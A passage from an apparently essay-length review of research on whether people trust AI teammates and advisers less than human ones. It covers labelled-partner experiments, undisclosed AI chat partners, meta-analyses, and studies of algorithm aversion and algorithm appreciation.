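Designers rated their partner's trustworthiness after the first round of choices and their trust in the partner after the second. The AI label lowered perceived trustworthiness by 0.19 on a five-point scale (p = .03, meaning that a gap at least this large would occur about 3% of the time if the label had no effect). Each extra point of perceived trustworthiness was associated with 0.69 more points of trust. The label's total effect on trust was −0.25, of which −0.13 (−0.19 × 0.69) was an indirect effect through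 perceived trustworthiness. Designers did not feel significantly less similar to a partner labeled "AI", so perceived dissimilarity probably doesn't explain the result.

Some of the paper's figures are inconsistent, however. The text gives a 95% confidence interval of −0.26 to −0.04 for the indirect effect, but a table gives −0.261 to −0.004. The table's interval fits the p-value better, and it includes effects very close to zero. Another table gives a simple correlation of only 0.01 between the label and perceived trustworthiness, which is hard to reconcile with the main analysis.

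Georganta and Ulfert examined cognitive and affective trust separately. Designers had less cognitive trust in an "AI" partner than in a human one, but their affective trust was not significantly lower. They also identified less with the team when their partner was an "AI". Team trust averaged 3.80 in the human-AI pairs and 4.00 in the human pairs, a difference just short of significant (p = .061). Both kinds of pair performed equally well.

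The people who played the AI also trusted their partners less than other software developers did (3.57 against 3.85). They knew the designers were human, so a low opinion of AI can't be the reason. Pretending to be a machine may have made them feel less involved, or the designers may have written more curtly to a partner they took for software. If the designers did write more curtly, the AI label made the conversation worse, which may explain some of the designers' own loss of trust. The researchers had trained the software developers to write alike but had less control over how the designers replied.

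It's also unclear how many designers believed the story. The researchers removed anyone who could not say which kind of team they were in, so the rest remembered what they had been told, but they may not have believed it.

### Adding another person

Study 2 added a marketing expert to the same task and used 106 teams of three. In just under half of the teams, the software developer was again a person labelled as an AI. Georganta and Ulfert expected the label to reduce trust in individual teammates and, through that, trust in the team. They found no significant indirect effect (−0.04, 95% confidence interval −0.12 to 0.01). Team identification was also almost the same in both kinds of team. In both, people who found their teammates trustworthy and similar to themselves trusted them more, and in turn trusted the team more.

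One possible reason the results differed is that a second human makes it easier to feel part of the group. In a pair, the only teammate is the AI, and someone who thinks of themselves as human may struggle to think of the two of them as "us". Georganta and Ulfert also suggest that people had few reminders that their teammate was an AI, because they used a text chat with no voice or body, and that people may have valued its expertise. But both were equally true of the pairs in Study 1, so they can't explain the difference.

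Team size may not be the reason either. The researchers ran two separate experiments rather than randomly assigning people to pairs or threes. The second experiment had fewer than half as many teams and drew partly on students from a Dutch university. A study with about 50 teams of each kind can reliably detect only gaps of roughly half a standard deviation or more, and the gap in cognitive trust in Study 1 was smaller than that. Georganta and Ulfert suggest introducing AI teammates into groups that already have at least two people, which may be good advice, but they did not directly test the comparison behind it.

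*Investigating the Effects of Perceived Teammate Artificiality on Human Performance and Cognition* also examined people's beliefs about a third teammate, but it measured performance rather than trust. People who thought the teammate was artificial performed worse than the others overall but better on the hardest task. Labeling a teammate as artificial may therefore help or harm performance, depending on the task.

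### Reading about a new colleague

Georganta and Ulfert (2024), in *My colleague is an AI! Trust differences between AI and human teammates*, asked 127 people, mostly students, to imagine working in a five-person team that was organising an author's book tour. The team's data analyst had to leave, and participants read a profile of the replacement. About half of the profiles described a "data analyst" and the others a "data analyst AI agent", with the same skills and record. Participants didn't work with the new colleague or anyone else, so the partner's behaviour couldn't vary.

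Participants rated the AI as less trustworthy than the human (3.75 versus 4.02 out of 5). They also had less affective trust in the AI, but about the same cognitive trust, the reverse of the pattern in Study 1. The table shows the gaps for all three experiments, measured in standard deviations and calculated from the published averages.

| | Cognitive trust (AI / human) | Gap | Affective trust (AI / human) | Gap |
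|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, pairs | 3.95 / 4.25 | 0.36, significant | 3.40 / 3.51 | 0.11 |
| Study 2, teams of three | 3.93 / 3.95 | 0.03 | 3.21 / 3.44 | 0.33 |
| Imagined colleague | 4.24 / 4.28 | 0.06 | 3.58 / 4.02 | 0.54, significant |

Differences in set-up may explain the reversal. In the imagined team, everyone read the same account of the analyst's competence, so they had little reason to rate the AI's competence lower, while designers in the chat had to judge competence for themselves. The chat guidelines also told every software developer to avoid emotions, which may have made it hard to feel close even to partners labelled as human.

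Still, all six differences favour the human. This pattern fits a small general preference for human teammates at least as well as the idea that the label reduces only one kind of trust. The affective ratings may exaggerate the preference, because McAllister's statements about closeness don't suit software.

The 127 participants also made two decisions that Georganta and Ulfert treated as trust behaviours. For example, they could have a supervisor distribute the tasks, let each member pick their own, or let the whole team decide, which counted as the most trusting choice. The label made no difference to these decisions. But the average score was only 0.58 out of 4, so most people had chosen the least trusting options and the label could hardly have lowered their scores further. Participants might also have wanted a supervisor to distribute the tasks regardless of what they thought of the new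 analyst.

### Following an AI more than a "human"

In *Trust in an AI versus a Human teammate*, Zhang, Chong and colleagues (2023) paired every participant with an AI but told some of them that their teammate was human. People accepted the teammate's decisions more often when they knew it was an AI. The AI's skill at the task affected how well the pair performed, but people's beliefs about its identity did not.

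In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, people's opinions did not match their behaviour. Participants accepted more decisions from the AI than from the "human", but they rated a low-performing "human" as more competent and helpful than an AI that performed at the same level. They also felt under more time pressure with the "human". If the researchers had used only a questionnaire, they might have concluded that people favoured human teammates.

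The task was solving chess puzzles, and participants may have followed the AI because most people know that computers are better than humans at chess. The project page for the research, *Trust in an AI Versus a Human Teammate*, reports the same result for a second task, designing trusses, the frameworks of connected bars that hold up roofs and bridges. Trusses leave more room for design than chess puzzles do, but they have to bear a load, and people may reasonably expect a computer to be good at calculating whether they will. We can't tell from either result whether Ines would follow an AI's advice about the mood of a harbour poster.

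A label can also have almost no effect on behaviour. In *Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation* (2026), people decided how many tokens to contribute to a group that included a bot labelled as either human or AI. The researchers used an equivalence test, which can rule out effects above a chosen size, and found that any effect of the label was smaller than 5 tokens, or 5% of what each person had to spend. The rest of the group's contributions had a much larger effect.

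However, participants saw only the group's combined contributions, so they could not tell what the "AI" had done. Creative partners usually know who made each suggestion. If Ines received a list of ideas without names, she couldn't tell which ones to discount as the AI's.

When a study compares only "human" and "AI" labels, a gap in trust could mean that the AI label lowers trust or that the human label raises it. *Label Over Logic?* (2026), a study of how people judge faulty arguments, also included comments with no label. Average trust ratings were 3.69 for commenters labelled as human, 2.93 for those labelled as AI, and 2.83 for those without a label. Here the human label raised trust, and the AI label made little or no difference.

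These commenters were strangers making arguments, which is different from working with someone. In an ordinary team chat, people usually assume an unlabelled partner is human, so labelling the partner an AI might well reduce their trust in it.

### AI teammates that nobody announced

In *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction*, Yan, Jin and colleagues (2026) put AI agents into three-person text chats without telling the 786 participants. The teams ranked survival equipment, discussed an ethical dilemma or did a creative writing task. Participants could not reliably tell AI teammates from human ones. They judged 32% of the AI teammates to be AI, but also 28% of the human ones. They were no better at telling them apart in the creative writing task than in the other two.

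People trusted the AI teammates slightly less than the human ones, rating them 5.22 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.47 for the humans, a gap of about 0.17 standard deviations. Most participants had not identified the AI, so distrust of a teammate they knew was an AI can't explain most of the gap.

The agents' instructions better explain the gap in trust. Yan and colleagues told about half of the agents to be supportive and the other half to be contrarian. The supportive agents scored 5.57 for trust, about the same as human teammates, while the contrarian ones scored 4.87. The contrarian agents therefore lowered the AI average, and the overall gap could have disappeared if more of the agents had been supportive.

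This is a problem for creative teams, because a teammate who disagrees can be useful. In the stage-design workshop, P14 helped her partner by disagreeing about a set of images. If people trust an agreeable AI more, a high trust score may show only that the AI praised their ideas.

Yan, Han and colleagues (2025), in *The Social Blindspot in Human–AI Collaboration*, used the same design with 905 people in August and September 2025. They asked about psychological safety, the feeling that one can take risks in a team without being punished, but did not measure trust. Contrarian agents lowered psychological safety and the quality of the discussion. Supportive agents improved the discussion without changing how safe people felt. The two papers may draw on some of the same sessions, so they should not count as independent confirmation of each other.

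People can rate an AI partner below a human one even when most of them think the AI is human. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions* (2026), people played a game that involved exchanging descriptions with a partner. The partner was a person, an ordinary GPT-5, or a GPT-5 told to keep its descriptions short and use analogies, as people do. Of those who worked with this humanlike version, 59% thought it was human, compared with 12% for the ordinary version and 84% for actual humans. Yet human partners got better ratings than the humanlike AI on every question in the exit survey. Those who suspected it was an AI may have rated it lower for that reason, and it may also have been a worse partner.

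### Making advertisements with GPT-4o

The largest of these experiments on creative work measured what teams produced and how they worked but had no trust scale. In October 2024, Ju and Aral (2025), in *Collaborating with AI Agents*, had 2,234 people make online advertisements for a think tank's annual report. Each person worked for 40 minutes with either another person or GPT-4o. The AI could see the workspace, chat, write and edit the text, choose pictures and generate new ones with DALL-E 3. Its only restriction was that it could not submit the finished advertisement.

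People working with the AI produced 50% more advertisements per person than people working with another human, though human pairs still made more in total. Independent raters scored the human-AI teams' text 0.32 points higher on a seven-point scale and their images 0.14 points lower. When Ju and Aral ran a sample of the advertisements on X, where they received almost five million views, the two kinds of team did about equally well overall.

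Ju and Aral suggest that people may have trusted the AI's choice of images less than its text, but they didn't ask participants about this. GPT-4o may instead have been worse at choosing pictures. Two humans could also argue about a picture until they found one they both liked, as the stage designers did. Preferring human judgment about images may have been reasonable with the AI models of 2024, but it may not be with those of late 2026.

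The AI wrote 58% of the text in its teams, compared with 50% for a partner in a human pair, but this difference may not be a sign of trust. The average share in a human pair is always 50%, however much the partners trust each other. The system also prompted GPT-4o every ten seconds to decide whether to do something, so it could add text that nobody had asked for. People also risked little by letting it write, since they could change anything before submitting it.

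The AI's share of the writing rose by 6.6 percentage points around the time that someone praised its work. Praise between humans had no significant effect of this kind. Perhaps people tested the AI, found that it could write and then gave it more to do, which is how cognitive trust should grow. Or they may have been friendliest when they had already decided to let it write the next piece of text.

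People also treated the AI less like a colleague in their messages. They sent it 56% more messages than people sent to a human partner, but a larger share was about the task and a smaller share was social or emotional. In one human pair, someone apologised for being away to get coffee, and their partner told them to take their time. Social and emotional messages were associated with higher output in human pairs and lower output in human-AI teams. Such messages may help two people build affective trust, while with GPT-4o they mostly took time.

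Ju and Aral did not tell participants whether their partner was a human or an AI until the end, so their experiment doesn't test the effect of the label either. In a survey before the reveal, 94.5% of those who had worked with the AI were scored as having recognised it, far more than in the chats that Yan, Jin and colleagues studied. The AI was probably easier to spot because the session was longer and it inserted whole blocks of text at once. The scoring also raised the figure, because Ju and Aral counted a neutral answer as a belief that the partner was an AI. By the same rule, only 57.4% of people in human pairs correctly identified their partner as human.

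*Personality pairing improves human-AI collaboration* (2025) examines how the personalities of people and AI agents affect the advertisements they make together. It also uses ratings, clicks and viewing time to measure the results. It has the same number of participants (1,258) as Ju and Aral's human-AI teams and the same number of raters, so it probably analyses the same sessions.

### Does trust in an AI teammate fall over time?

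*AI-teaming* (Schmutz, Outland and colleagues, 2024), a short review of research on human-AI teams, concludes that adding an AI teammate often reduces trust and that trust in the AI tends to fall over time, but it overstates the evidence for both claims.

The review's evidence for lower trust in AI teammates comes mainly from two papers by Georganta and Ulfert, who are also among its five authors. It cites the registered report for the claim that overall trust is higher in human-only teams. But the report mainly found lower trust in a partner within pairs, and its direct comparisons showed no significant difference in team trust in either study. For the claim that teams generally trust new human members more than a new AI, the review cites the experiment with the imagined book tour, which involved no real team and found the same cognitive trust for both. Schmutz and colleagues mention the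 chess study as an exception and attribute it to the known strength of chess programs.

The claim that trust in AI teammates falls over time rests on a 2020 review by Glikson and Woolley and a 2019 conference paper by McNeese and colleagues. Both came out before ChatGPT, so neither could include the kind of AI teammate that writes, draws and discusses a poster. Schmutz and colleagues attribute the decline to people expecting too much of an AI at first and then finding out what it can't do. They say that trust tends to build in human teams.

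This explanation is hard to reconcile with Georganta and Ulfert's view that people start out wary of AI teammates. If people are wary at first, experience with a good AI should raise their trust. Experience should lower their trust if they begin too hopeful, and that may be a healthy correction. Either could happen, depending on the person and the system. Someone who has only seen impressive demonstrations may start out too hopeful, while someone who remembers Midjourney drawing a stone for "Rock" may start out wary.

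None of these experiments can settle this question, because the longest session lasted about an hour and a half. A longer study would also have to separate the effect of time from the effect of the AI's mistakes, since poor performance lowers trust in human teammates too. Researchers would need to give people an AI whose performance stayed constant for several weeks, and repeatedly ask how much they trusted the AI and their human colleagues.

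## What the pooled studies show

The experiments with human and AI teammates have produced conflicting results, and most are too small to show whether people generally prefer humans. A meta-analysis converts each study's result into an effect size and averages them, giving more weight to the precise ones. Recent meta-analyses find little or no average gap in trust, but the gap in a particular situation can be large and can favour either humans or AI. In all of these meta-analyses, a negative effect size means that people responded better to the human.

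### Partners who do equally good work

*Psychological and behavioural responses in human-agent vs. human-human interactions* (Zhou, Corbett and colleagues, 2025) covers 162 studies in which a person dealt with one partner, either a human or an artificial one such as a robot, chatbot or virtual character. The human and artificial partners had to have the same role and perform equally well, and could differ only in voice and appearance. Any difference in trust therefore cannot be explained by one partner making fewer mistakes. The researchers could calculate averages from 146 of the studies.

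| Response to the partner | Studies | Average gap (Hedges' g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural trust | 18 | −0.02 | −0.16 to 0.12 |
| Subjective trust | 25 | −0.11 | −0.23 to 0.01 |
| Social alignment, including taking advice | 22 | 0.00 | −0.10 to 0.09 |
| Likeability | 28 | −0.35 | −0.54 to −0.16 |
| Competence | 23 | −0.46 | −0.61 to −0.30 |
| Responsibility for outcomes | 12 | −0.51 | −0.72 to −0.30 |

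Behavioural trust means taking a risk on the partner or relying on them when the outcome is uncertain. Subjective trust is what people report, for example about how reliable the partner seems.

If ratings follow a bell curve, these differences mean that a randomly chosen rating of a human partner would be higher than a randomly chosen rating of an AI partner about 63% of the time for competence, but only about 53% of the time for trust. If there were no difference, it would be higher 50% of the time.

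### Less competent, but just as persuasive

People can think an AI partner is less competent than a human one and still rely on both equally. One explanation is that a rating can take many values, while a decision to follow advice often has only two. Suppose Ines has to say which of two harbour photographs is older. She rates Karl's competence 6 out of 7, the AI's 5 and her own 3. She has good reason to follow either Karl or the AI, so the difference between 6 and 5 doesn't affect whether she takes their advice.

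People can also rate a partner's competence based on its abilities in general, but they rely on it for a particular task, and the two partners performed equally well on this one. Some risks depend little on competence. If Ines has to decide whether a partner will return her money, she cares more about honesty, and she may think a program has less reason to cheat her than a person would.

The two averages also come from different sets of studies, so they don't prove that the same people gave low ratings and then relied on the partner anyway. The chess experiment by Zhang and colleagues is better evidence of that, because its participants accepted more decisions from an AI than from a supposed human they rated as more competent.

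A similar pattern appears among customers. *Automated Versus Human Agents* (Gelbrich, Roschk and colleagues, 2026) pooled 943 effect sizes from 327 studies of robots, chatbots and algorithms doing the work of human employees. In Cohen's d, the gap in perceived competence was about −0.27, while the gap in behaviour towards the machine, such as choosing it, was about −0.04 and not significant. However, of the 51 results on that behaviour, 48 concerned algorithms, which turn an input into an output without much conversation, and three concerned robots. The finding is therefore weak evidence about how people behave towards a chatbot that discusses a poster with them.

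The competence gap also depends on how people meet the partner. Zhou and colleagues found a gap of −0.71 face to face but −0.28 through a computer. When the human and artificial partners looked alike, the gap was −0.17 and no longer significant. Most AI writing and image tools work through a screen, so the smaller figures probably apply better to them.

### Why reported trust is harder to judge

The confidence interval for subjective trust runs from −0.23 to 0.01, so people might report slightly less trust in artificial partners, or no less. The gap was about −0.17, within this range, in the chats where Yan, Jin and colleagues did not announce which teammates were AI.

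Zhou and colleagues also calculated Bayes factors, which compare how likely the data are under two hypotheses. For behavioural trust, the factor was 0.077, so the data were about 13 times as likely if there was no difference as if there was one. For subjective trust, it was 0.358, so the data were about 2.8 times as likely if there was no difference. Factors between one third and 1 are conventionally considered ambiguous, and the subjective trust result falls just inside that range.

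A Bayes factor depends on how large a difference the researchers expect if one exists. In their main analysis, Zhou and colleagues assumed a 50% chance that any difference would exceed 0.71 standard deviations. Under that assumption, a real difference of 0.1 standard deviations can be hard to distinguish from none. The strong result for behavioural trust is therefore better evidence against a large difference than against a tiny one, although the main findings held up when the researchers tried other assumptions.

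The average for subjective trust may also hide real differences between the studies, which accounted for about 77% of the variation in results, compared with 61% for behavioural trust. The rest was due to chance. People might trust an artificial partner much less in one setting and slightly more in another. The researchers found only weak evidence that it mattered when participants answered the trust questions. Differences between questionnaires could explain some of the variation.

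Customers seem to judge machines more harshly than they judge people. Gelbrich and colleagues found a gap of about −0.39 in appraisals of the machine itself, which include trust and other attitudes. They didn't require the pooled studies to match the partners' performance, and fewer than a third of those studies involved a real interaction.

### What an average of −0.21 means for a new case

For their paper *Not All AI Is Created Equal*, Zehnle, Hildebrand and Valenzuela (2025) pooled 440 effect sizes from 172 studies, with 76,142 participants, on how consumers respond to AI and to humans. People slightly favoured humans on average, with a mean effect size of −0.21 (95% confidence interval −0.29 to −0.14), and chance is an unlikely explanation. The data and code are in *Welcome To Our Meta-Analysis Online Repository*.

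The confidence interval shows only how precisely the researchers know the average. The prediction interval, which shows where the gap in a new, similar comparison is likely to fall, ran from −1.20 to 0.78. Another experiment could therefore find a very strong preference for humans or a strong preference for AI and still be consistent with the earlier results.

True gaps in these data have a standard deviation of about 0.5. If they follow a bell curve, roughly a third of new comparisons would favour AI. About half would favour humans by 0.2 or more, and about a fifth would favour AI by at least that much.

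These figures describe the average response in an experiment, and individuals within an experiment differ too. The average of −0.21 alone is very little help in predicting whether Ines will listen to Karl or to an AI, so it makes more sense to ask what kind of situation she is in.

### When the gap grows or shrinks

Zehnle and colleagues compared many kinds of situation. These differences were among the clearest:

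| Situation | Effect sizes | Average gap (Cohen's d) |
|---|---|---|
| The human is an expert | 355 | −0.27 |
| The human is not an expert | 83 | 0.01 |
| The AI performs worse than the human | 28 | −0.53 |
| The AI performs equally well | 102 | −0.23 |
| The AI performs better | 35 | −0.11 |
| The AI has extensive autonomy | 351 | −0.28 |
| The AI has limited autonomy | 86 | −0.05 |
| Each participant responds to one partner | 393 | −0.19 |
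| Each participant responds to both | 47 | −0.38 |

Better performance helps the AI, but people did not clearly prefer it even when it outperformed humans (the gap of −0.11 was not significant). The data don't record which side performed better for 275 of the 440 effect sizes, so this comparison uses only part of the evidence.

The autonomy result fits what the creative writers told Gero and colleagues, since none of them wanted a helper to take the lead. The last two rows matter for people who write prompts together. In most experiments, a participant meets either a human or an AI, but Ines works with Karl and the AI at the same time. Comparing them directly may make her more aware of what the AI lacks.

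The gap did not differ significantly between subjective tasks (−0.26) and objective ones (−0.19). It was also about the same whether or not the AI explained itself, though only 13 effect sizes came from studies with explanations. The average gap was smaller for AI that signals it can recognise people's uniqueness (−0.13 against −0.24). This difference was not significant either, although Valenzuela said, according to Esade's *Not all AI is created equal*, that any such AI will get a more positive response.

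The type of task mattered more. The gap was −0.45 in law and public safety and −0.40 in social welfare, compared with −0.12 in operations and management and −0.18 in entertainment and lifestyle, which is perhaps the closest category to designing a poster. The gap was −0.83 for AI labelled as a robot, based on 13 effect sizes. However, *AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025), another meta-analysis, found that preferences for AI were stronger for robots than for algorithms. The effect of a physical body, which image generators lack, is therefore unsettled.

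The presence of other people may also matter. In *Agent-Related Perceptions of Automated Versus Human Agents*, Miederer, Gelbrich and colleagues (2026) found that the gap in perceived competence between automated and human agents was about −0.92 in tasks where customers risked losing status in front of bystanders, compared with −0.28 in tasks without that risk. When the risk was to the customer's own self-esteem, as in private tutoring, the gap disappeared, possibly because people don't expect a machine to judge them. So someone might happily show an AI a bad first draft in private but think less of the AI when a colleague is watching.

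Both figures for bystanders are further from zero than the overall average of about −0.27, although an ordinary average would lie between them. The researchers adjusted each figure separately for study characteristics, which probably explains this but also makes the exact sizes less dependable.

### Has the preference for humans faded?

Zehnle and colleagues found that the gap was −0.33 in studies published before 2010, −0.47 in 2010–2014 and −0.42 in 2015–2019, then shrank to −0.12 in the latest period. The gap in feelings about AI shrank most, from −0.60 in 2015–2019 to −0.17. The gap in judgements went from −0.31 to 0.02, so people on average no longer judged AI worse than a human. The gap in behaviour shrank from −0.32 to −0.19.

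That last figure seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that people trust both kinds of partner equally in practice, but Zehnle and colleagues seem to use "behavioural" broadly. They put 131 effect sizes in that category, while only 67 in the whole dataset came from studies that measured actual behaviour, so the category probably also includes intentions.

Esade says much of the decline has happened since 2022, when ChatGPT and DALL-E reached the public. The data don't support that date well, because the newest studies in the latest period, labelled 2020–2025, came out in 2023, and researchers had probably run many of them before ChatGPT appeared. The kinds of study may also have changed. If researchers tested more assistants and fewer robots after 2020, the average gap would shrink even if nobody's opinion had changed.

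Gelbrich and colleagues also found that the gap narrowed over time for chatbots and algorithms, though not for robots. When Miederer and colleagues extended that dataset to November 2025, the gap in perceived competence barely changed. But most of the data were the same, with 97 results on competence compared with 88 in the older analysis, so this isn't good evidence that opinions have stopped changing.

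### Why the averages differ

Zhou and colleagues' figure of −0.02 and Zehnle and colleagues' figure of −0.21 are compatible because they measure different things. Zhou and colleagues averaged each type of response separately. Zehnle and colleagues' overall average combines feelings, judgements and behaviour, so it can't serve as a measure of trust. If Zhou and colleagues had combined their results the same way, the dislike and competence results would have moved their average away from zero.

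Matching the partners' performance may explain some of the difference, but it can't explain all of it, because the gap in Zehnle and colleagues' data was still −0.23 when the AI performed as well as the human. However, the human in their studies was usually an expert, whereas Zhou and colleagues required both partners to have the same role.

Results may also depend on whether people interact with a partner or only imagine one. Zhou and colleagues found that people expected an artificial partner to be much worse at qualities such as rapport and empathy when they only read about it (−0.71, from five studies). In 12 studies where people interacted with a partner, or believed they did, the gap was 0.08 and not significant. Georganta and Ulfert also found a larger gap in affective trust when participants imagined a colleague than when they chatted live. Most of Zehnle and colleagues' evidence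 came from text-only studies that offered participants no real incentive.

Zehnle and colleagues conclude that the gap shrinks as studies become more realistic, but their individual comparisons support this only weakly. The gap was −0.16 with real incentives and −0.22 without, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and it was slightly larger in field studies than in other studies.

None of these averages comes from people writing prompts together. Zhou and colleagues included only encounters between two parties, so they left out cases where two people share an AI. Gelbrich and colleagues excluded studies in which a machine replaced an employee's colleague, though those would have been closest to Ines's situation.

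The systems were also old. Zhou and colleagues searched for studies in February 2024, and none of the generative AI studies they found met their criteria. Most of the artificial partners in their data followed rules, used older machine learning or were controlled by a hidden person. The averages record how people treated such partners and provide a baseline for later studies, but they can't show how people treat the models of late 2026, which can discuss an image and defend a choice.

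### The puzzle of the fellow student

Zehnle and colleagues found no average preference between human and AI partners when the human was not an expert (0.01, with a confidence interval of roughly −0.17 to 0.19). In Han and colleagues' study, the stage designers' partners were students and recent graduates with little experience of generative AI, so we would expect little or no preference for them. Yet Han and colleagues reported that participants tended to trust their partners more than the AI.

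The gaps vary widely, so a single workshop can easily differ from the average. The AI may also have seemed inferior, since a pair that asks for "Rock" and gets an image of a stone has some reason to doubt the generator. The average gap for inferior AI was −0.53. The designers also worked with a human and an AI partner at the same time, and only the human offered opinions about the images.

Another explanation is that the partner had the relevant expertise. P16 may have known little about stage design, but knew better than anyone which images P16 liked. In a shared project, what the pair wants depends on both people's preferences, and each person knows their own best. An outside expert could judge the lighting or composition without knowing those preferences.

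*AI aversion or appreciation?* covers more than 160 studies with over 80,000 participants, according to MIT Sloan. Jackson Lu, a co-author, says in MIT's *How we really judge AI* that people prefer AI only when it seems more capable than a human and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. When either condition failed, the average gap was −0.50, favoring humans. Choosing an image that expresses two people's idea of a poem seems to need personal treatment, so people might prefer a human partner even to a highly capable AI.

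The theory fits the designers well, but the evidence for it is indirect because coders, not participants, rated how capable AI seemed in each study and how much personal treatment the task required. A coder who already expected people to want a human for a task might have rated it as more personal.

An experiment could test whether the student's advantage comes from knowing the shared aim. A fellow student and an equally accurate AI would advise on two kinds of question, such as whether the poster shows the right lighthouse and which version best captures what the pair had in mind. If knowing the shared aim explains the advantage, people should prefer the student only on the second kind. If they prefer the student on both, the label or the relationship is a better explanation.

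### Turning to AI after losing trust in people

People's choice of adviser also depends on what they think of the humans available. In *Trust in AI emerges from distrust in humans*, Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas (2025) gave 55 psychology and nursing students in Colombia 30 short scenarios. In each, the students chose whether to ask an AI such as ChatGPT, a voice assistant, a peer, an adult or a priest. They chose an adult 35% of the time, the AI 28% and a peer 25%.

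How often students chose the AI depended heavily on the question. The AI received about 74% of the choices in nine mostly factual scenarios, such as finding the year someone invented the light bulb, but only about 8% in the other 21. The students had rated their general trust in peers higher than their trust in AI (3.58 against 3.16), yet they chose the AI slightly more often overall, probably because so many scenarios asked for facts.

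In three scenarios where most students chose the AI, those who trusted priests, peers and adults less were more likely to choose it. Galindez-Acosta and Giraldo-Huertas call this "deferred trust" and suggest that people transfer their reliance from humans to AI. The study's statistical models predicted the choices poorly, scoring between 0.54 and 0.63 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. They scored much better on average precision, but even random guesses score well on that measure when most people make the same choice.

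The students also had to choose somebody, so a student who trusts peers and adults less will choose the AI more often, even if their opinion of it stays the same. After an argument with Karl, for example, Ines might ask an AI about images instead of him without thinking any better of the AI's taste.

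## Perceived reliability, errors and checking

Ines can learn much more about an AI from its results than from an argument with Karl. She starts with an expectation, perhaps from an impressive demonstration or a friend's complaints, and revises it when she sees what the AI produces. Her revised opinion then affects how closely she checks the next result.

### How a bad result changes a belief

Two people can see the same mistakes and reasonably reach different conclusions, because one may have been surer of their expectations beforehand. Suppose Ines expects eight of every ten images to match what she asked for. A simple way to model her belief is to act as if she had already seen ten images, eight of them good. After three failures in a row, she has eight good images out of 13, so her estimate drops to 62%. If she had been less sure, as if she had seen only five images, four of them good,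 the same failures would lower her estimate to four out of eight, or 50%.

What a mistake means also depends on who or what made it. A person who adds two numbers wrongly has probably slipped. A calculator that does so is probably broken and will get more sums wrong, so one error is a good reason to stop using it. Someone who thinks of an AI as a kind of calculator may reject it after a mistake they would forgive in a person.

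Ines's opinion of the AI then affects what she can learn about it. She won't notice its mistakes if she stops checking it, or its improvements if she stops using it. Anyone who gave up on image generators in 2023 may still judge them by that year's models.

Only users can judge whether a generated image matches what they meant, so Ines, who wants rain, and Karl, who wants lanterns, could disagree about which of the same ten images are successes. Users also have to decide what caused a failure. The designers who typed "Rock" and got a stone could have blamed either the generator or their own wording, and only a fault in the generator would be a reason to trust it less.

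### Twelve wrong answers in a row

Maehigashi, Tsumura and Yamada (2022), in *Experimental Investigation of Trust in Anthropomorphic Agents as Task Partners*, tested how trust changes when a reliable partner suddenly starts making errors. They recruited 258 people online in Japan and analysed the answers of 156. Participants either did mental arithmetic or identified the emotion on a face, with a partner introduced as an AI, a person or a social robot. They saw the partner's answer before giving their own. The partner got the first 12 problems right, the next 12 wrong and the last 12 right. Participants rated their trust from 1 to 7 before they started and after every four problems.

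Before the arithmetic task, people trusted the AI more than the human. The published test statistic implies a large difference, about 0.9 standard deviations. Trust did not differ in this way before the emotion task, presumably because people expect computers to be better at arithmetic than at reading faces. Across the two tasks combined, people trusted the AI more while their partner was still answering correctly.

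Trust in the AI probably fell further than trust in the human when the errors began, but the paper is unclear about this. The researchers report that a "difference value" between the ratings before and after the first errors was lower for the AI, but they don't state which rating they subtracted from which. A steeper fall for the AI seems more likely, because trust in the AI started higher and the researchers conclude that human-like features might help to prevent both too much trust and too little. Maehigashi and colleagues report no significant difference between the partners in the later stages, so trust in the AI seems to have lost its initial lead without falling clearly below trust in the human.

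Participants did not see the correct answers, so they had to notice the partner's mistakes themselves, as Ines has to with an image. This is easy with a two-digit sum and harder with a face that could show either fear or surprise.

### Betting on the worse forecaster

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is named after people's tendency to choose a human forecaster over a more accurate algorithm. In its five studies, more than 2,300 people forecast either how well business students would do or how US states ranked for airline passengers. Participants could bet a bonus on a statistical model's forecasts or on a human's, either their own or another participant's. In four of the studies, the researchers first randomly assigned people to see practice forecasts, with the correct answers, from the model, the human, both or neither.

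The model was always the better bet, since human errors were 15–29% larger in the student studies and 90–97% larger in the airline studies. Yet people who had watched the model were less likely to bet on it than people who had not. This was usually true even of those who had seen it beat the human, though in one airline study the effect in this group could have been due to chance. Watching the human make bigger mistakes did not significantly reduce bets on the human.

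Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people learn more from a model's mistakes than from a person's. Participants' confidence ratings support this, but their estimates of accuracy don't. In the largest study, people who had seen no forecasts expected the model to rank 30 of the 50 states exactly right and themselves to rank 17. Those who had seen the model's forecasts expected 15 from it, and those who had made practice forecasts expected eight from themselves. Experience therefore roughly halved both estimates, but they remained far above the true figures of about six for the model and two for the participants.

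People were therefore right to think less of the model after seeing it work, but they still shouldn't have bet on a worse forecaster. Most people who were equally confident in the two forecasters chose the human, perhaps because they thought humans were better at learning from mistakes and improving with practice. That is a fair criticism of a fixed formula, but Ines can change the prompt after a bad image. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it even slightly. Prompting gives people more influence than that, though a new prompt doesn't guarantee a better picture.

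### Preferring the algorithm before it fails

The opposite result is called algorithm appreciation. Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm appreciation*, asked people to make an estimate, showed them advice and let them revise their answer. Everyone in a given comparison saw the same advice, but the researchers told some that it came from an algorithm and the rest that it came from other people. The table shows the average weight of advice, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (adopted).

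| Estimate | Advice from "an algorithm" | Advice from people |
|---|---|---|
| A person's weight from a photograph | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| Next week's chart position of a song | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| How much someone would like a possible date | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| A person's weight, second test | 0.50 | 0.35 |

People gave the algorithm more weight even for romantic attraction. Logg and colleagues asked 119 academics who study judgement to predict the result, and the academics expected people to favour human advice on average.

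These findings are compatible with algorithm aversion because the participants had not seen the algorithm make any mistakes. In the earlier studies, people who had seen no forecasts also tended to prefer the model or were indifferent. The preference also depends on whose judgment the algorithm is compared with. In another of the 2019 experiments, 88% of people bet on an algorithm over another participant, but only 66% bet on it over themselves. Seventy national security professionals gave little weight to advice from either people or algorithms, and their forecasts were less accurate than those of ordinary participants when the advice came from an algorithm.

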